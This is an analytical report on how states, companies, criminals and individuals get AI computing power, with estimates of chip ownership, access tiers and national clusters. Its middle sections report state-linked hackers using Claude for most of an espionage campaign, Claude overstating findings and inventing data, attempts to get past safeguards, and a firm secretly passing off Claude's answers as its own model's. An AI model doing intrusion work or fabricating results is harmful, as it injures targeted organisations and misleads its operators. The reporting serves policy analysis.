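# Access to computing power by type of actor: sovereign clusters, reserved cloud capacity, hourly cloud rental and consumer hardware

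## What computing power is, how it is counted and who holds it

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most of it now comes from specialised chips. States, companies, armed groups, criminals and private individuals all use these chips, but their access differs widely. A government may own a hall full of them, a company may reserve them for years, and a student may rent one for an afternoon or have one at home in a gaming computer. Comparing these actors requires a common unit and a rough estimate of how much compute the world has and who has it.

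### Operations, chips and the H100-equivalent

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A job's size is the number of FLOP it needs, and a chip's speed is the number it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, the main chip in AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure as its reference. The rating is for 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but often good enough for AI. With 16-bit numbers the chip is about half as fast. The largest training run for which Our World in Data lists an estimate, that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, needed about 940 septillion FLOP, which would take a single H100 some 15,000 years at its rated speed.

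Developers therefore divide such work among tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, each chip needs memory that can keep up with its arithmetic. Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, inside the same package, so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. Memory speed matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters (the numbers it learned) from memory.

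The chips also need fast links to one another, because they constantly exchange intermediate results during a large training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips on one campus can do a training run that 100,000 chips scattered among as many owners could not easily do. A chip count doesn't reflect these links, so two actors with the same count may differ greatly in what they can train, though much less in how many separate copies of a small model they can run.

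Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running set of estimates by a research nonprofit, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and one Amazon Trainium2 as about two thirds of an H100e. For chips that cannot work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed instead.

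The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a convenient but rough unit. It is based on the manufacturer's peak specification and ignores memory and the links between chips, so it is less accurate as a measure of how well chips run models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. A difference of a fifth between two actors' H100e totals therefore means little, but a tenfold difference means a lot.

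### What the chips do

Training is the computation that produces a model. Before a big training run, developers do many smaller ones to find out what works, and these experiments can use more compute in total than the final run. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

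Someone who only wants to use a model can skip the first two costs, either by running an open-weight model or by using a model through an API. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its user has to find chips to run it on, owned or rented, but the developer cannot take the model back after the download. With API access, the model stays on the provider's machines. The customer sends and receives text, pays by use and needs no AI chips, but the provider can monitor the traffic and close the account.

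Actors that use open-weight models to stay independent of closed-model providers get somewhat weaker models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months between January and June 2026. An actor that could never afford to train a leading model may therefore still run one that would have been among the best a few months earlier, if it can get the chips for inference.

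### From government laboratories to companies

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was a public machine, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, with more than fifty times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 systems and found that companies' share of the measured performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures from the same survey.

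In the survey's breakdown by country, the United States had about three quarters of the measured performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had very little.

These numbers are still widely cited, but they are out of date, and Epoch AI has retired the dataset. The survey covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, though Pilz and colleagues thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. The exact percentages are open to doubt. Google says little about where it deploys its own chips, so the survey missed much of what later proved to be the world's largest fleet, and its private and American shares were probably too low as a result. Chinese owners are also secretive, which has the opposite effect on the American share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the survey's Chinese figures as lower bounds. The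 shift from public to private ownership is much too large to be explained by these gaps.

### Owners

Epoch's newer estimates start from chip sales instead of buildings. Its researchers estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold, mostly from the designers' reported revenue, and then assign the chips to buyers using earnings statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. This method includes chips in data centres that nobody has announced.

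Epoch AI calculates that the American hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, and most of that came from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

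Ownership is less clear below the largest companies. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips), had about 850,000 H100e, and xAI had about 550,000. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not fully break down, and dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of it. This gap makes small actors harder to study, because a customer who wants a few chips with few formalities may well rent them from these owners.

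Estimates of the world total also change. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and cut its total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Growth matters more than such corrections because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A holding that looked large at the end of 2025 will therefore be a smaller share of the total a year later if it doesn't grow.

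### Users

Chip ownership does not show how much computing power an AI developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share their parent companies' chips with advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI therefore made separate estimates of the total compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

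| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
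| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The quality of the evidence varies by row. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity was 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet resembles the mix Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first estimate.

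Anthropic's figure is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but so could an error in the memo. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips. OpenAI probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025, but its range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that the order of the top two is close to a guess.

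The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Google holds 5 million, a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total of around 20 million. The best-known AI developers together therefore used under a third of it. The rest was used to recommend videos, place advertisements and run other companies' products, or belonged to owners about whom the public knows little.

### Four different maps

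"Who has the compute?" has at least four correct answers. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips from an American cloud provider in a data centre in Malaysia. The chips belong to the provider if counted by owner, to the Chinese company if counted by user, to Malaysia if counted by host country, and to the United States if counted by the owner's nationality. The owner and the host government can switch the machines off or seize them, so counts by owner and host country matter for control. What an actor can do with AI depends on the computing power it can use, but counts by user are the least complete of the four. Epoch's estimates cover only five developers, all American or American-owned.

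In practice, the share of compute located in a country also differs from the share its companies own. The latest estimate by host country, published in *The Epoch Brief* in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), puts 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch derived these shares from customs records and included the chips that China makes for itself. American companies own more than 72%, because the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI alone own over three quarters, some of it in data centres abroad.

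Site-by-site evidence is more limited. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest, but all 60 or so together account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute.

China's share is 15% in the old survey of clusters, about 10% by location and just over 5% by ownership. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. The ownership figure counts chips that went to private and state-run companies based in mainland China, but not chips those companies rent abroad. It also excludes chips that reached China in breach of the American export controls that have restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022. Epoch added these smuggled chips to its data at the end of April 2026, but as a separate category.

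Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of all compute in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that went missing from legal supply chains according to indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and corrects for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Trade records also point to smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding the smuggled 3% to the 5% in the ownership figure closes more than half of the gap with the 10% in the customs-based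 map, although the two also differ in method and period.

The 90% range for smuggled compute is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but less than a third as much compute as Google owned.

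## Kinds of actor and kinds of access

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can lose access to them if the provider decides to cut it off, a risk it would not face with smuggled chips in its own building. A comparison of actors should therefore consider who each actor is separately from the terms on which it gets compute.

An actor's type is only a rough guide to how it gets computing power. Many actors fit a pattern in which states own clusters, companies sign long cloud contracts, criminals rent by the hour and hobbyists buy gaming computers. The exceptions include the richest AI developers and at least one group of state-sponsored spies.

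### Four tiers of actor

An actor tier is a class of actor ranked by resources, which include money, staff and legal authority as well as chips.

A major power is a state that can finance AI infrastructure on the largest scale and can direct the companies on its territory. Only the United States and China clearly qualify. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023), an audit of 55 countries, places only these two in its top group, with 29.3 million servers in the United States and 15.8 million in China. These figures cover servers of every kind, and the American lead in AI chips is much larger.

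The regional government tier includes every other state, from Britain and Japan to countries without a supercomputer. These states have budgets, courts and police, but they buy most of their AI chips abroad and cannot count on a domestic company for a leading model.

A well-funded non-state group, such as a company, research institute, armed group or criminal organisation, has money and staff but no sovereign authority. The individual category covers one person, or a few friends, spending their own money. RAND, an American research institute, uses a finer scale for attackers that also accounts for skill and time.

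Large companies fit this scheme badly. Google owns about five times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined, and in 2023 Meta bought 30 times as many H100s as the British government did for its new national research facility, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Both companies still belong in the non-state tier, because they must obey courts and export rules that a government can change.

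Hackers with state backing are harder to assign to a tier. If a state pays and directs them, they belong in its tier, but outsiders often cannot tell whether one does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, probably run from Changsha in China, that used the company's Claude models against roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group gathered material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic named no sponsor. The operators could have been acting on their own or working at a low level for a major power.

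### Four ways to get chips

A kind of access is a set of terms on which an actor gets computing power. Four kinds let the actor use actual chips.

A sovereign cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that a state can direct and that no foreign party can readily withdraw. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" more broadly, for any amount of compute that works as a single system. Reserved capacity is cloud compute that a provider commits to one customer by contract, usually for months or years. Burst cloud is compute that a customer rents on demand for hours or days. Consumer hardware is what anyone can buy in a shop, typically a gaming graphics card or a powerful desktop computer.

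| | Sovereign cluster | Reserved capacity | Burst cloud | Consumer hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of linked chips or more | Dozens of chips to over a million | One chip to hundreds, sometimes more | One chip to a handful |
| Time to obtain | Usually years | Weeks, or years if the provider must build first | Minutes, if chips are free | Hours to days |
| Guarantee of supply | Strong for existing chips, weaker for foreign replacements | As good as the contract | Little or none | Strong while the machine works |
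| Who can withdraw it | The state itself | The provider and the governments with power over it | The same, often at shorter notice | Almost nobody, short of seizure |
| Who can see its use | The state; outsiders may spot the site and its power use | The provider sees the customer, chips and hours, but usually not the content | The same, though the provider may know little about the customer | Almost nobody |
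| Whose law applies | The state's own | That of the contract, the provider's home and the host country | The same, on the provider's standard terms | That of the user's country |

The columns run from large to small, but control does not follow that order. In the last three rows, a gaming computer is more like a sovereign cluster than like anything a cloud company sells, because its owner answers to no provider and works largely unobserved.

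Governments can police large computing installations much more easily than small ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can detect large-scale AI work because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and that they can restrict access to the chips because these are physical objects. The researchers advise regulators to leave small-scale compute alone, partly to protect privacy.

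Two actors can have different kinds of access to the same machine, depending on their relation to it. When a university wins a grant of time on a national supercomputer, the machine is a sovereign cluster for the ministry that owns it and reserved capacity for the university. The university applies for a fixed allocation, which the centre's staff can monitor and the funder can end. This differs from a commercial reservation mainly in law, since the machine and the data may stay under the jurisdiction of the university's own government. The Tony Blair Institute found that researchers without such a machine in their own country sometimes send their data abroad and accept a technology company's terms.

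A criminal group with stolen cloud credentials belongs in the burst cloud column, but on worse terms than a paying customer. It can start within minutes and spend up to the victim's limit, but either the victim or the provider can cut it off. The provider sees the activity under the victim's name, which helps hide the group until somebody notices the bill. The group has no contract to rely on and may be subject to the criminal law of several countries.

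### The tiers do not predict the access

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while a person with a gaming computer owns the chips in it. American government agencies have the resources of a major power and still pay to use Claude.

The overlap between kinds of actor is greatest where they use the same commercial model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations and a lone French-speaking political activist who targeted 42 and breached at least 14. Both used Claude, and the activist's usage was billed to other people. Anthropic concludes that AI has given non-state actors the same capabilities as states, and that the two now differ more in intent than in sophistication.

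The cases don't fully support that conclusion. Anthropic picked the most notable operations it had found, and a count of victims doesn't measure how hard or valuable each one was. The Russian group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and mail from at least eight organisations. The activist mostly hit political parties, media and their suppliers. Still, one person without an AI chip of their own ran a campaign that Anthropic thinks would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

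### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-documented mismatch between an actor and its type of access involves a state at the top of the ranking. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected customers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

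The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

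Anthropic inferred these shares from the pace and pattern of activity. They measure effort rather than importance, since choosing a target takes little time but determines what the operation is for. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress another preliminary estimate, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing record, 2026).

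At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected the error the next day. Several requests per second is far more than a person could type, but a large commercial service could easily handle it.

Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably the most outdated part of the case, because models have improved a great deal since then.

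Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the evidence included the group's choice of targets, the network it used to hide its traffic and its working hours, which matched the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, is more cautious and describes the group as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". Anthropic shared technical evidence with partners but left it out of the public report, so readers cannot check much of the attribution themselves.

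### API access as a substitute for hardware

GTG-1002 had servers for its own software but needed no AI chips, because it used customer accounts to reach a model running on Anthropic's chips. This is API access, a fifth kind of access. It lets an actor use a model, without training one, and without AI chips of its own.

A customer can start within minutes and scale up as far as the provider allows. Dishonest customers can get around the provider's limits by opening more accounts. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to reach nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude in a day, or about 35 a second.

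This access is convenient but exposes the user, because the provider of a model, unlike most companies that rent out chips, can read what its customers do with it. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

The provider's government can intervene too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both for every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Fable was generally available again by September, but the episode showed that even allied governments and companies could lose a leading model abruptly. A regional government that relies on API access has a much weaker guarantee of supply than one with a modest cluster and an open-weight model.

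Monitoring has limits. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded. When Anthropic banned one large pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

Safeguards also stop some customers from using the strongest public model for certain purposes, so a malicious user is limited to the best model whose safeguards he can get past. Anthropic found that staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of its safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model.

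### Why an actor with its own compute would choose it

Chinese companies own far more chips than an operation of this size could need, but Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group used an American model because it was the state of the art, and that American chip controls had kept China from training one as good. He argued that the group "had to" use a service that Anthropic could monitor, and that the United States would lose this visibility if it loosened the controls.

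The argument about quality is plausible, because chips are of limited use to an actor without a model worth running, and Claude was unusually good at long programming tasks. But "had to" is too strong, because open-weight models already existed and Graham expected that many available models could soon support such an attack. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since it campaigns for chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors.

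There are also more mundane reasons. A country's chips mostly belong to companies that use them for other things, and a state hacking team may have no better claim to them than any other government office. Setting up a model takes time and staff, whereas Claude Code, the product that GTG-1002 used, could already write programs and operate other software. A foreign commercial service may also help conceal the hackers, because their traffic mixes with that of millions of legitimate users and does not lead back to a government data centre.

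Companies with their own chips may also use API access to help train their models. Alibaba has its own cloud business and Qwen models, but Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026. The company used Claude's answers to train Qwen and used Claude to help with its AI research. Anthropic says that copying a model's abilities this way takes a fraction of the time, compute and cost of developing them independently, but doesn't specify the fraction. API access supplemented Alibaba's large stock of chips and let it do more with them.

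Some state operators now seem to combine the two approaches. Deepwatch, a security company, describes an intrusion campaign by suspected Chinese state operators who used a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so the operators may not have used Anthropic's chips at all. In that case, Anthropic would have had little chance to watch them or cut them off.

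Customers who choose a domestic provider may still have their requests processed by a foreign one. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese developer Moonshot was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model Kimi's. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu, including video from cameras outside military facilities. The user thought a Chinese company was processing the data.

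## Sovereign clusters

A state can avoid what happened to Moonshot's customer by running models on its own machines, and many governments now say they want "sovereign compute". They use the phrase for very different things, from a supercomputer owned by a ministry to an Amazon data centre on national territory.

A cluster's sovereignty depends on where the machines are, who owns and operates them, who makes and services the chips, who supplies the electricity, and who has the authority to decide what the machines do. Most countries with a cluster can keep some of these factors under national control, but hardly any can do so for all of them with a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

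### Location

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) presents the first world map of AI chips that anyone can rent. It covers all the cloud regions of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, which a customer selects when renting. For each region, the paper records which of five Nvidia chips were on offer, from the V100 of 2017 to the H100. It also draws on interviews with ten experts.

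The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. The researchers grouped countries by the best chip available. Fifteen countries besides the United States and China had the A100 or H100, which are suitable for training, and formed the "Compute North". Thirteen had only the V100, which is better suited to running finished models, and formed the "Compute South". The rest of the world was the "Compute Desert", which included all the poorer countries and a few rich ones, such as the United Arab Emirates, which had three cloud regions but none of the chips.

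These groups matter because a government can enforce its rules most easily on machines within its borders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a Compute North government could demand an audit before anyone trains a model on local machines, while a Compute South government could do little more than decide which finished models run there. The power over training is probably weaker than this suggests because, as they note, developers can usually send a training job to the United States without losing much performance, so a strict audit in Dublin might just move the job to Virginia.

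The study's main weakness is counting regions rather than chips. By that measure China was ahead of the United States, 27 to 22, although the United States has several times as much compute. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret, and none of the experts would or could disclose it. The census also left out Google's own chips, smaller providers, private clusters and government supercomputers. The three groups are still useful for thinking about location, but the counts are too old and too crude to rank countries today.

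### Ownership, supply and command

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the same researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) later examined how much AI compute a country has on its territory and the home countries of the data centres' owners and the chip vendors. They cover nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 132 AI-capable regions in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training. The United States had 26 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, although the earlier census had also found chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru. All of those were V100s, so the later study probably used a stricter standard, and the two counts don't show a trend.

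*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment, and for 56% of the investment in projects with a reported AI use. By investment value, Chinese companies operated 5% of the projects and companies from the host country 11%.

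The operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its companies abroad as well as over its territory. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. A French ministry that rents computing power from Microsoft in Paris therefore has to consider American as well as French law. A legal claim does not guarantee control, since the company may resist and the host government may forbid it to comply.

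The 48% figure is rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and leaving those projects out raises the American share to 75%. They also used investment as a stand-in for computing power and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom. Even with these limits, it is clear enough that an American company often runs the data centre a country pays for at home.

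Almost no country has sovereign clusters if sovereignty requires making the chips domestically. Outside China, AI clusters run mostly on chips that American companies design and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan, so even the United States depends on foreign factories. A supplier cannot easily take back a chip it has sold, but the owner still needs spare parts, software updates and, after a few years, replacements. Some governments also worry about more direct interference. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having built in that capability.

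American suppliers now market computing products as a way for countries to gain sovereignty. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* treats control over data that crosses the border as one established meaning of the term, and a foreign vendor can meet that demand fairly easily by keeping the data in the country. Stanford HAI surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase local control over machines and data but also make buyers more dependent on the seller. According to CIO Dive's account of the survey, a country that builds on Nvidia's products would find it costly to switch to AMD or Intel, and OpenAI's offer gives local access to its models but no control over the underlying systems.

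Any national grid can power a research cluster, but electricity supply is a serious concern for a site that needs as much power as a city. A country that imports its fuel may own every chip in such a site and still depend on foreign suppliers to keep it running. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) describes talks in London, Brussels and Washington that began with grid connections and transformers and ended with arguments about jurisdiction and trust.

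The power to decide how a cluster is used matters most, and the country where the cluster is located doesn't always have it. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, on servers that it controls and that a treaty protects much like an embassy. The servers hold records and do no AI work, but a state could place AI chips abroad on the same terms. An American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi is the opposite case, because it is on the UAE's own territory but has a foreign operator.

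### National clusters beside a private fleet

No national cluster comes close to OpenAI's rented fleet of about 1.74 million H100e.

| Cluster | Owner | Chip designer | Size (H100e) | Power | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | Energy Department | AMD | About 44,000 | About 30 MW | 2.5% |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | 4.6% |
| UAE–US AI Campus, first phase | Emirati group G42 (buildings) | Nvidia | About 250,000 when full | 200 MW | 14% |
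| One EU gigafactory, planned | Public-private consortium | Probably Nvidia | About 230,000 | Not fixed | 13% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol | Nvidia | About 5,400 | About 5 MW | 0.3% |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | Mostly Nvidia | About 38,000 chips of mixed types | Unknown | Roughly 2% |

The sizes of El Capitan and Isambard-AI are calculated from their chip counts and the makers' rated speeds. The figure for the Emirates is projected from the number of chips per megawatt at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the gigafactory figure is a projection that assumes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The last column compares every cluster with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which overstates the relative size of the newer and planned clusters.

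El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, meets nearly every criterion for a sovereign cluster. The federal government owns it, uses it mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons and can change its workload at will. American civilian researchers have access to much less computing power. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that the National AI Research Resource pilot, which pools government machines with donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, offered the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s for the whole country. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, but it is relying on Nvidia and Oracle to help build it.

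China has gone furthest in replacing foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and has cost about $6.4 billion. Its computing power grew from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. In Shenzhen, a cluster of about 10,000 Ascend chips is also meant to use domestic networking and software, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication.

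This independence limits how quickly China can add computing power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, has 1.475 million H100e, about 18 times as much as Horinger, and gets about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, when Nvidia's chips will also do nine times as much computing per gigabyte. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Building its most sovereign clusters is therefore China's slowest way to add computing power, which helps explain why Chinese companies still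 rent and smuggle American chips.

China's state programmes extend far beyond these two sites. Under "East Data, West Computing", the government designated eight national hubs and moved data centres towards the western provinces, where electricity is cheap. In 2023 the country had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, according to Hanso (2025). Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, puts the official national total for June 2025 at 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. This equals about 800,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI alone used six months later.

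The campus in Abu Dhabi is more ambitious than anything in Europe but, in one sense, less sovereign. It is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, which *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) equates to a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. The plan includes a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42's data-centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The Emirates supply the land, power and buildings, but the chips need American export licences, so the US government could stop the cluster from growing by refusing the next one. The original plan also had OpenAI and Oracle operating Stargate, but OpenAI had still not signed a lease by mid-September, The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported.

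The EU already owns supercomputers, but they are small. Its joint programme, EuroHPC, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and lets researchers use supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland for free. LUMI has 11,912 AMD chips, and in 2024 Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought it might be a serious alternative to the commercial cloud. However, its rated speed is equivalent to only about 2,300 H100e. JUPITER in Germany, which opened in 2025, has ten times as much. Each of the planned AI gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips, another tenfold increase. The European Commission proposed four or five of them in February 2025, with a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. They would have mostly European owners but would almost certainly use American chips.

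Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, cost about £225 million. The government funded it, a British university runs it, and researchers apply for time on it, so it is sovereign in most respects, though its hardware is American. OpenAI's computing fleet is more than 300 times larger.

India's government instead subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from approved private companies, which had offered about 38,000 by late 2025. Nagar and Eaves describe the scheme as a marketplace, which is more accurate than "cluster" because the chips, though located in India, belong to many owners. The scheme could not support a model that needed all 38,000 chips to work together. The government's influence comes from its subsidies and its power to regulate.

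### Is private American compute sovereign?

Private companies own nearly all American AI compute. Counting only El Capitan and its sister machines as sovereign would give the US government a smaller sovereign stock than Huawei has at one or two sites. That count seems implausibly low because it ignores what the government could do with the private machines.

The US government's main tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and perform them before other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities under the act, which protects companies from liability if obeying an order makes them break another contract. The text is broad enough to cover cloud computing, though it predates it by half a century, and a company could dispute the act's scope in court. Congress must renew most of these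 powers every few years.

Outright seizure would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills because no statute authorised it. To run Colossus 2 as a government machine, a president would probably need a new law and would have to pay the owner. The government would also need the owner's engineers, because a cluster of this size breaks down constantly without people who know the system.

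The government can forbid a use of computing power much more easily than it can compel one. The order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 took effect almost immediately. An order to hand over 100,000 chips for a secret training run would take longer, since the provider would have to move other customers, get security clearances for staff and secure the building.

American private compute is as safe from foreign withdrawal as any sovereign cluster. But the government can direct its use only in an emergency, and doing so would be slow and lead to a legal fight. It seems best to count this compute as an enormous reserve that the government must pay the market price to use in normal times.

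China and the United States differ less in government control over computing power than a list of owners suggests, but China's government has more informal influence over Huawei than the US government has over American companies, and courts constrain it less. Beijing can expect Huawei to cooperate even in peacetime, whereas an American company can refuse a contract it doesn't like unless the president is willing to use the law to compel it.

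### What a state can do with its own cluster

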